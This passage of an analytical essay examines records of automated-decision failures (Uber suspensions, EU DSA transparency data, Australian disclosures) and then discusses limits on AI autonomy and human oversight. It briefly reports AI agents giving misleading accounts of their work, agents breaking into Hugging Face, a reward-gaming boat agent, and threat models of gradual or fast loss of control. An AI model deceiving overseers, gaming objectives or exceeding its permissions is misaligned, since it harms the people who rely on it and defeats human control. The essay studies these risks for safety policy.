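The years in the monitor's entry probably came from the press, since DutchNews.nl and The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* both gave 2020 to 2022. But both also reported that the complaints came from France. The software seems to have recorded the Netherlands as the place where the drivers worked because the regulator and Uber's European head office are there. Some Dutch drivers may have lost their accounts too, but anyone who used the entry to count harms by country would get the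 wrong answer.

The AI Incident Database relies more on people, who submit news reports that its editors group into incidents. Its closest entry, *Uber Allegedly Wrongfully Accused Drivers of Fraud via Automated Systems*, concerns drivers in the UK and Portugal. The summary describes an allegation in a lawsuit, but one of the five reports filed under the entry announces that the drivers won.

*Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU* (2023), a press release from Worker Info Exchange, the campaign group that brought the case, describes an April 2023 ruling by Amsterdam's appeal court on four drivers whom Uber had dismissed for alleged fraud. Uber staff in Krakow were involved, but the court found that their role was not "much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber had not made clear what qualifications or knowledge these employees had, and the drivers had no chance to give their side.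 In October 2023, a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply with the ruling, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

In April 2021, an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to reinstate a group of UK drivers because it regarded their dismissals as solely automated decisions (the judgment is summarised in UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021)). The problem was therefore on the public court record more than five years before the Dutch authority's fine.

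Court findings are the best of these sources on what Uber's staff did, because judges could ask for evidence and hear both sides, but the findings cover only a handful of drivers. The regulator's case is broader. However, Uber contests it, and The Next Web notes that neither side has published the full decision.

### What platforms report about themselves

Legally required reports don't depend on a journalist noticing a failure. The largest collection of these reports is the EU's database of statements of reasons, which receives billions of entries every six months. Its main weakness is that the platforms fill in the entries themselves.

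*Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) examined the form and 131 million statements from ten days in November 2023. Only eight of the form's 33 fields were always mandatory. Eleven were mandatory in certain circumstances, eight were optional, and the instructions were unclear about the other six. The form had no field for how a user could challenge the decision, although the DSA requires platforms to give users that information.

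Papaevangelou and Votta (2025), in *Trading nuance for scale?*, studied 439 million statements from eight social media platforms and found that the form doesn't ask for the language of the content either, so nobody can use the database to check whether a platform leaves more decisions to software about Maltese content than about English content.

The form does have a field for whether a decision was fully, partly or not automated. This is close to the information an outsider would need about human review, but platforms don't use the field consistently. Trujillo and colleagues found that X marked nearly all its decisions in the second half of 2025 as not automated. X also reported making practically all of these decisions on the day the content appeared, which the researchers consider implausible for manual work.

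Platforms also publish periodic transparency reports, and since July 2025 the EU has required a standard format for them. This allowed Trujillo and colleagues to check the two sources against each other by comparing the number of actions that each platform took on its own initiative for breaches of its terms. That number should be the same in both sources.

| Platform | Actions in the EU database | Actions in the platform's own report |
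|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million |
| Pinterest | 168.6 million | 184.3 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.8 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| YouTube, excluding adverts | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
| X | None | 20.9 million |

Facebook's figures in its report and in the database differ by about 7 per cent, while YouTube's report contains roughly 176 times as many actions as YouTube recorded in the database. Differences in classification may explain some of the gaps. For example, Snapchat attributed 1.76 million actions in the database to notices from users and others, but only 2,961 in its report. Classification can't be the whole explanation, because Snapchat's statements totalled just 2.45 million.

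Some entries also arrive late. The DSA requires platforms to submit statements "without undue delay", but X sent almost none for the first 56 days of the period. Its median delay was about 31 days, and TikTok's was nearly 18.

Trujillo and colleagues rated X's database entries 1 out of 5 and its transparency reports 4.67, and they suspect that separate teams produce the two. They recommend clearer definitions of automation, and software that checks each transparency report against the rules before publication. The definitions seem more important, because an automatic check can reject a blank field or a wrong language code but would accept "not automated" even when it is false. Matching figures in the database and the report wouldn't prove much either, since the same company supplies both.

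### What government agencies disclose

A public register lists systems rather than failures. An agency records the software it uses to make decisions so that people can find out about it before anything goes wrong.

Australian freedom of information law similarly requires agencies to publish how they make decisions that affect the public. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner tested how well this works for automated decisions in *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*. In October 2025, it searched the websites of 23 agencies that have legal authority to automate decisions, using simple searches a member of the public might try.

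Of the 23 agencies, four (17 per cent) disclosed that they automated decisions, nine (39 per cent) referred to automation without confirming that they used it, and ten (43 per cent) did not mention it. None had published a policy on when and how it automates decisions.

Some of the 43 per cent of agencies may have had nothing to disclose, because an agency can have the authority to automate and never use it. The commissioner's office didn't ask the agencies whether they had used it, and found outside evidence of automation at only one of the ten. The public can't tell from an agency's website whether it has nothing to disclose or has failed to disclose its automation.

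A disclosure about AI can also leave out ordinary software. One regulator stated that it did not use AI in compliance or decision-making without human oversight. The commissioner's office found from other sources that the regulator used automation to calculate fees in its online portal. If that automation is a simple calculator, the statement was accurate even though it omitted the calculator.

Even the four agencies that disclosed their use of automation did not clearly explain how they used it. One of them, the health department, gave brief examples of where it could automate decisions. The Ombudsman later criticised the department's aged care assessment tool for a similar lack of explanation.

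From 10 December 2026, organisations under Australia's privacy law must also disclose in their privacy policies when a program makes, or substantially shapes, decisions that significantly affect people, according to Mondaq. The words "substantially shapes" mean that an organisation can't avoid the duty just by having an employee sign off on the result. But a privacy policy won't show how often the program is wrong.

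### Why incident counts are not rates

Comparing how often two systems have recorded incidents requires knowing how many decisions each system made. Suppose a database lists 50 incidents for a fraud-detection program that made 10 million decisions, and five for another that made 10,000. The first program has ten times as many recorded incidents, but its rate is five per million decisions, while the second program's rate is 500 per million.

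The AI Incident Database files an event under an existing incident if it involves the same system, has the same causes and does similar harm, according to a note in the database's *Uber Locked Indian Drivers out of Accounts*. One entry can therefore cover a single driver or thousands. The rule suits a catalogue of the ways systems fail, but it makes the number of entries a poor measure of harm.

One company's treatment of its drivers can also produce several entries. AI Incident Database's *Uber drivers* lists the fraud accusations, poor notice about profiling and an opaque pay algorithm as separate incidents. A separate entry in the OECD monitor, *AI-Driven Deactivation Policies at Uber and Lyft Disproportionately Harm Drivers of Color* (2023), covers automated deactivations from three years before the fine. More entries may reflect more harm, or only more interest from journalists.

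Calculating a failure rate requires counts of both failures and actions. Incident databases record failures but not the total number of actions. The EU's moderation database records decisions but not which ones were wrong, because platforms submit their statements before any errors come to light. Waymo's record is unusually informative because it includes both crashes and miles driven. The only public count of affected Uber drivers is the company's own figure of 126, which covers one kind of removal in one year.

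### Slow harms and late discoveries

Incident databases work best for events with a date, a place and a victim who knows what happened. Suppose a faulty pay formula costs each of 50,000 drivers €1 a day. Together they lose more than €18 million a year, but no newspaper would report one driver's loss, and each driver sees only their own pay. Someone has to compare many drivers' records to discover the fault.

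Harms spread across many people fit badly into incident databases, even when they get an entry. A multiyear study of gig workers alleged that Uber and Amazon used algorithms to pay people different amounts for the same work. The AI Incident Database entry *Uber drivers* lists this as one incident, dated 8 May 2014. The effects of ranked feeds are even harder to record. Researchers measured a shift in political opinion among X users, but it was visible only in the average of a large group, so no user could have reported it.

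How soon a failure is discovered depends largely on whether the public can see it. X users spotted Grok's posts about Hitler within hours, and US regulators opened an investigation 25 days after the first known case of a Waymo car passing a stopped school bus. Michigan began automatically accusing people of fraud in October 2013, one at a time and in private, and the full count of reversed findings came out in August 2017. Uber's suspensions of drivers went back to 2018, the drivers' complaint reached the French regulator in 2020, and Uber was fined for automated decisions in 2026.

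The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) warns in *AGD consultation paper use of automated decision making by government* that some risks stay hidden until a person asks for information or seeks a review of a decision. If few people do either, as in Michigan, a record with few failures may only mean that nobody has looked for them.

### What a useful record needs

Many of these problems come from missing or badly defined fields. The table lists the fields that would have prevented most of the confusion about Uber, and what is publicly known for each.

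| Field | Entry for Uber's suspensions |
|---|---|
| When the conduct began and ended | 2018 to 2022, according to the Dutch authority |
| Where the affected people were | Europe; the complaint came from France |
| What the system did | Suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings; whether it also removed some permanently is in dispute |
| How many people it affected | No public total |
| How many decisions of this kind it made | Unknown |
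| Whether a person reviewed the action | No, according to the authority; Uber says a person reviewed permanent removals |
| Who made each claim, and its status | A regulator's decision, which Uber said it would appeal |
| What the operator corrected | Uber has stopped the violations, according to the European Data Protection Board |

The OECD monitor's entry has separate fields for the industry, the type of harm and the people affected, among others, but none for human review. That comes up only in the written summary, which a model writes. A researcher who wanted every incident in which software acted alone would have to read the summaries one by one and trust that they were accurate.

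The record should show whether a person reviewed the decision before or after the system acted, what the reviewer could see, how long the review took, and whether the reviewer had the authority to change the result. A yes-or-no field for human review wouldn't be enough, because both Cigna and Uber could have ticked "yes" for decisions that a person had barely considered. Operators should also report how often reviewers changed the result. Recording this needn't be much extra work for a large company, since the software that presents cases to reviewers can log the time and outcome automatically.

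Journalists and volunteers usually can't get these details, so an incident database also needs "unknown" as an answer. If editors leave the field blank, some readers will assume that nobody reviewed the action, and others will assume that somebody did.

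## What these systems imply for limits on autonomy

These records are incomplete, but they show how organisations treat human review once it becomes expensive. This matters for more capable AI too, because many plans for controlling such systems rely on a person to approve their actions.

### The argument from precedent

The argument has two premises and a conclusion.

1. Operators stop reviewing individual actions when volume, speed or cost makes review expensive.
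2. More capable systems will take more actions, take them faster and make each one more expensive to review.
3. Safety plans for such systems should therefore not assume that a person will approve each consequential action.

Most of the cases fit the first premise. There are too many feeds for people to approve each one, and a car must brake too quickly to wait for human approval. At Cigna the obstacle was probably cost. That case is especially worrying for a safety plan because the company kept its reviewers but cut each review to about a second, so anyone who checked only for a doctor's signature would have thought the safeguard was working.

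The cases are a biased sample, though, because anyone who looks for systems that act without review will mostly find operators who dropped it. A bank that has two employees approve every large transfer doesn't make the news. Operators can bring review back, as Michigan did in 2015 when it stopped letting software decide fraud cases alone. The law also regularly affects whether organisations keep humans in the loop or remove them, as *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) points out. Cigna, for example, used doctors because many states required it.

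Who is harmed by mistakes seems to matter as much as the cost of review. Waymo employs helpers because a stranded car is Waymo's problem. Michigan's agency collected penalties from people it had wrongly accused, so it had little reason to pay for checks. It would be more accurate to say that operators drop review when it is expensive and the errors mostly hurt somebody else, and the evidence supports this well. This explanation also implies that companies will keep checking their own large payments, however capable the software becomes.

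The second premise is about the future, but AI agents, programs that use a language model to plan and carry out a task in many steps, already provide some evidence for it. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, agents produce plans and intermediate results faster than users can meaningfully review them. Each item is also harder to judge. A moderator can usually judge a post by reading it, but someone checking one step of an agent's work has to know the plan, what the agent has already done and what the step will make possible later. In one study the paper cites, experienced software developers took shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent would follow its plan.

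Suppose an agent does 50 jobs a day for a company, and each job takes 200 steps. Reviewing all 10,000 steps at a minute each would take about 167 hours, a day's work for 21 full-time employees. But if only two steps in each job could do serious harm, such as sending a payment or deleting records, one person could spend five minutes on each of those and finish in a little over eight hours.

So even if the second premise is true, reviewing the consequential actions may still be practical, provided someone can identify them beforehand. Payments and deletions are easy to list. But Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) warn in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that operations that each seem safe can combine in harmful ways. An agent might copy customers' addresses into a spreadsheet, save it in a shared folder and later send a supplier a link to that folder. A reviewer could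 approve all three steps without noticing that together they disclose the addresses.

One objection is that people will learn to supervise agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* replies that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions the user has to authorise as they happen. Better tools could also make review easier, for example by checking routine properties automatically, but agents sometimes give misleading accounts of what they did. Wood and Rebera accept that in some cases another machine, which doesn't get tired or distracted, may be the appropriate overseer. That might work well, but a person would still not be approving each action.

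Human review is still worth requiring for certain actions, but a sensible plan also has to work when a reviewer approves something she should have stopped. Such mistakes may become more likely as systems improve, because the more a system can do, the less practice its operator gets and the less prepared she is for the rare case that needs her. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this the "irony of automation" in 1983.

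### How far the comparison with narrow systems goes

The main objection to the argument is that narrow systems can take only a few kinds of action and cannot pursue goals outside them. Quakebot can only publish earthquake stories. Michigan's program made tens of thousands of false accusations, but it couldn't hide wage records from the people who later reviewed its work or persuade an official to leave it running. By contrast, OpenAI's general-purpose agents could run code against outside computers, and in July 2026 they broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* discusses this break-in among several incidents from that year.

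The objection is right about the machines, but the argument from precedent is mostly about the people who run them. A manager has the same reason to save money on reviewers whether the software locks accounts or maintains a company's servers. The range of actions the software can take could still change the manager's decision. If a system could ruin the company that runs it, the company may pay for review that nobody would buy for a spam filter. The precedent is therefore more convincing for ordinary business agents than for the most dangerous systems.

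General agents could also make review worse in a way that a fixed rule can't. Developers often train language models on people's approval of their output. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns that if tired reviewers approve whatever sounds fluent, training on those approvals may reward confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which are even easier to approve. The paper presents this as a possible feedback loop and doesn't show that it occurs in deployed agents.

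A small action set doesn't guarantee that a system will do what its designers wanted, either. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) describes a program trained to score points in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It left the course and circled indefinitely, earning a high score without finishing the race. This was harmless because the boat was only in a game. Waymo's school bus fault was a similar failure, but it involved cars that could hit a child.

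### Two routes to very large harm

Writers who worry about catastrophic harm from AI describe two ways it could happen. Many small effects could add up, or a single system with wide powers could do enormous damage before anyone can stop it.

Chan and colleagues describe the slow route as a series of low-stakes decisions that together can be destructive and hard to fix. Their example is a rent-setting algorithm that may have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States. They also warn of collective disempowerment, in which separate groups each have good reasons to delegate more to machines and none sees a risk large enough to stop. They stress that this would result from human decisions and is not inevitable.

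*When Autonomy Breaks* (Krook, 2025) builds on a similar idea, gradual disempowerment, which Jan Kulveit and colleagues set out the same year. Krook imagines an AI that is much more intelligent than people and acts in their interests. People would hand over more and more decisions because their own choices led to worse results, and they would gradually lose the skill to choose for themselves. Institutions would then start to resist human decisions. Krook compares the outcome to putting all of humanity under a legal guardian.

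Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the fast route with a nuclear false alarm. In 1980, they write, computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading towards North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. A program with the power to launch missiles on the first warning might not have left time for that comparison.

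The evidence on narrow systems is mainly relevant to the slow route. The experiment on X found a shift in opinion that no single user could have noticed. Australia doesn't let aged care assessors overrule the software, which is a small example of an institution preferring a machine's answer to a person's. Corrections were also slow, as in Michigan.

But the same evidence only weakly supports the idea that small effects will add up to a permanent loss of control. The measured effects of feeds were small, and people kept the power to correct Michigan's system and eventually used it. Gradual disempowerment would require that power to disappear, which did not happen in any of these cases. A more immediate concern is that organisations could introduce new systems faster than courts and regulators correct the old ones.

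Krook's version is harder to test because the harm doesn't depend on the system making mistakes. He holds that nothing can adequately compensate people for losing their autonomy, meaning their ability to determine the course of their own lives. That seems too strong if it covers every delegated decision, since a pedestrian loses nothing she values when a car brakes for her without anyone's approval. It is more convincing for decisions such as whom to marry or vote for, but fraud programs don't make those decisions.

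Narrow systems provide much less evidence about the fast route, but financial markets show that speed alone can be dangerous. *The impact of circuit breakers on market outcomes* describes the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within 20 minutes. More than 300 securities traded at least 60 per cent below their earlier prices. *Harmonized circuit breakers* attributes the crash to a single large order that seems to have briefly panicked the market. Many trades were cancelled the next day, but a missile launch can't be undone.

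The lack of a catastrophe from narrow systems is weak evidence that general systems will be safe, because the small set of actions a narrow system can take limits most of the harm it can do. A system with wider powers would not have that limit.

### Positions on full autonomy

Mitchell et al. and Adewumi et al. both oppose fully autonomous AI but define it differently. Mitchell et al. use five levels of autonomy. At the first, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths. At the third, it chooses which tools to use and how, and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the fifth, the agent is fully autonomous and can write and run its own code beyond the constraints its developers set.

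Mitchell and colleagues compared the levels by collecting claims about agents from research, company material, industry surveys and news reports, and sorting them by values such as safety, privacy and accuracy. They concluded that risks to people rise as users give up control, and found no clear benefit from the top level. They would accept systems that leave people some control. Their method is a reasonable way to map the risks, but it relies on what people have written about agents and doesn't measure how often agents cause harm.

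Adewumi and colleagues define a fully autonomous system as one that develops its own objectives without responsible human oversight. They give 12 arguments against building one. The first is that such a system could threaten human existence if it replaced the goal people gave it with a harmful one. They also argue that AI that learns from human data can pick up human faults such as prejudice and deception. They reject a temporary ban because some of their arguments would still apply however much the technology improved.

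An agent that writes whatever code it needs to meet a sales target set by its owner is fully autonomous under the first definition but not the second. Adewumi and colleagues also say that even autonomous weapons that only adapt to their surroundings would threaten human existence if nobody oversaw them. If that is right, whether a system sets its own goals is a poor basis for limits on autonomy.

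Neither ban would have prevented the false accusations in Michigan or the suspensions that led to Uber's fine, because the programs involved didn't write their own code or invent objectives. These bans mainly address the fast route.

Chan and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree. A system has more agency if people specify less about how to reach a goal, if it affects the world without a human in between, if it acts as though designed to achieve a measurable objective, and if it plans over a long period. Michigan's program affected people directly, but its rules specified every step. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning to increase engagement over several months has all four characteristics to some degree. These differences help explain why two systems with equally little human review might need different rules. Regulators would still need a way to measure agency, which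 Chan and colleagues leave to future work.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a more gradual change. *AI as Normal Technology*, their paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, separates the invention of AI methods from the development of products and from the slower process of adoption. They think companies need time to build products, reorganise work and deal with regulation. They are also sceptical of having a person approve every action, because the reviewer would start approving actions without properly checking them, or the company would lose business to a less careful competitor. They don't see this as a reason to give up on other forms of human oversight.

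In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan argue for resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. They point out that the main defences against computer worms were better software and faster repairs, not restrictions on who could use the internet. They concede that slow adoption offers little protection from criminals, who can misuse a new tool without first reorganising a company.

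The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, disputes much of this in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It argues that advanced AI may spread quickly, and it rejects the claim that controlling a system is enough if the system's goals don't match what people want.

Experience with narrow systems partly supports both sides. Driverless taxis have spread slowly, and Waymo had fewer than 4,000 vehicles in May 2026. But a faulty update reached its whole fleet within weeks, and X can change how it ranks posts for all its users in a day. Slow adoption therefore gives society time to prepare for a new product, but much less time to prepare for updates to it.

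Removing the human may also save lives. Mitchell and colleagues themselves mention robots that could defuse bombs, remove poisons or work in dangerous factories. Waymo's low crash rates suggest that removing the driver can protect people outside the vehicle too. In these examples, people can compare injuries before and after the human is removed.

The case is weaker for weapons. Adewumi and colleagues cite the philosopher Riesen's 2022 argument for autonomous weapons that reliably obey the laws of war, but object that he doesn't say whose laws or how anyone would verify the reliability. Wood and Rebera add that a targeting system might correctly identify an enemy fighter and still miss a moral reason not to attack, a kind of error that crash statistics would not reveal.

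A rule against acting without human review would therefore be too broad, because it would prohibit emergency braking along with automatic fraud accusations. It seems better to limit a system based on what it can do and how well anyone can measure its results.

### What each limit costs and where it fails

The most dependable limit is to restrict what the system can do, so that a harmful action is technically impossible. If the payment company's program has no permission to close accounts, a bad score can't cause it to close one. The restriction also prevents beneficial uses of the same action, such as X users having Grok edit revealing pictures of themselves.

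Restricting an agent's actions fails when a permission is broader than its purpose. In an example from Mitchell and colleagues, an agent given access to its user's bank account for shopping could also drain the account. Giving the agent a separate account holding €200 would limit the loss to €200. Agents that write and run their own code are harder to restrict. Developers can block simpler agents from contacting outsiders, for example, but an agent that runs new code may cause security breaches the developers didn't foresee.

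Operators can also cap how fast a system acts. Grok produced an estimated 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. A cap of 1,000 images an hour would have kept the total to 264,000 at most, still terrible but less than a tenth as many. It would also have delayed people with harmless requests. Rate caps do little about slow harm. Michigan's program made about 40,000 fraud findings with no staff involved in 22 months, about 60 a day, so no plausible cap would have stopped it.

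Stock exchanges use a related limit called a circuit breaker, which pauses trading when prices move too far. *The impact of circuit breakers on market outcomes* notes that these halts interfere with how trading establishes a fair price. People may also adapt to the limit. *Stock market circuit breakers* describes an argument that well-informed investors would place smaller orders to avoid triggering a halt, which could raise costs for ordinary investors. A scam network could similarly stay under a posting cap by using more accounts.

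Delaying irreversible acts gives people time to find mistakes. A platform could hide a suspended user's photographs for 30 days before deleting them, and email the user on the first day. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends something similar for agents, which would need explicit verification before continuing with a consequential course of action. Delay is harmful when a system must act quickly, as with braking or stopping a thief, and useless if nobody checks anything during the wait. Somebody must also decide which acts are irreversible, which isn't always obvious. An account lock can be lifted, but the customer's rent payment may already have bounced.

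For robots, the equivalent of a pause is a safe stop, which is only as safe as the place where the robot stops, as the San Francisco power cut showed. Office software needs a safe stop too, and its designers have to choose who is worse off when it stops. If a benefits agency switches off a faulty fraud program, it can keep paying everyone and lose some money to fraud, or suspend payments and leave honest claimants without income. A system also has to recognise that something is wrong before it can stop by itself, and Waymo's cars failed to recognise this when they drove into closed lanes.

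Under staged permits, an operator can expand only after good results on a smaller scale. Chan and colleagues suggest barring systems above a certain level of agency from sectors such as energy, finance and health care. They also mention a proposal for a regulator that would examine algorithms before use, much as the US government examines drugs. The main drawback is delay, and if driverless cars do prevent injuries, some people will be hurt because approval takes time. Permits also go out of date when the software changes.

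Kapoor and Narayanan are wary of restrictions that governments impose before anyone has demonstrated harm, especially those that bypass normal procedures or fall on companies not directly responsible for the harm. A permit for driverless taxis is precautionary, but it is mild by those criteria because it comes from an ordinary agency and applies to the company whose cars could injure people.

Every system should also have a named operator who is responsible for it and can stop it. Chan and colleagues insist that a system's agency doesn't reduce human responsibility, and compare its owner to an employer who is liable for hiring carelessly. An operator may need insurance and staff on call at night, which some small companies can't afford. The requirement fails against scam networks that hide their owners. It may also only provide someone to blame if the named person can't change the system.

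Handling appeals takes less work than reviewing every decision, but appeals come after the harm and miss people who never complain. An operator that relies on appeals alone depends on the people it has harmed to find its mistakes.

Because these limits fail in different circumstances, an operator can combine them. The payment company could deny its program permission to close accounts, pause it if it locks three times the usual number of accounts in an hour, and require an analyst to confirm any lock that lasts a day. A faulty update could then lock a few thousand accounts by mistake, but it couldn't close them, and an analyst would review the locks that lasted a day even if the customers never complained.

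The table applies the five questions to the four kinds of system. The last row lists the limits that seem most useful for each.

| | Feeds | Adverse actions | Posting programs | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What can it do? | Reorder and omit posts | Remove, suspend, refuse or penalise | Publish anything from a fixed template to any text or image a model can produce | Move, block the way, injure or kill |
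| How many people does it reach? | Potentially every user of a platform | One person per decision, but millions of decisions a day across platforms | Everyone who sees the post or alert | People nearby, though one fault can affect a whole fleet |
| How fast does it act? | Almost instantly, with effects that may build up over weeks | Often within seconds, though errors can last for years | Within seconds, and sometimes thousands of times an hour | Within a fraction of a second |
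| Can the act be undone? | Partly, since users may keep following accounts the feed showed them | Often, but not always the lost income or missed rent | The post can be deleted, but earlier readers may never see a correction | Not after a collision |
| Who can stop it? | The platform; users can sometimes switch to another feed | The operator, or a court or regulator much later | The operator, and regulators in some countries | The operator or the permit authority, but rarely in time to prevent a single act |
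| Most useful limits | Staged changes to the ranking, responsible operator | Restricted action set, delay before lasting penalties, appeal | Restricted action set, rate cap | Staged permits, safe stop |
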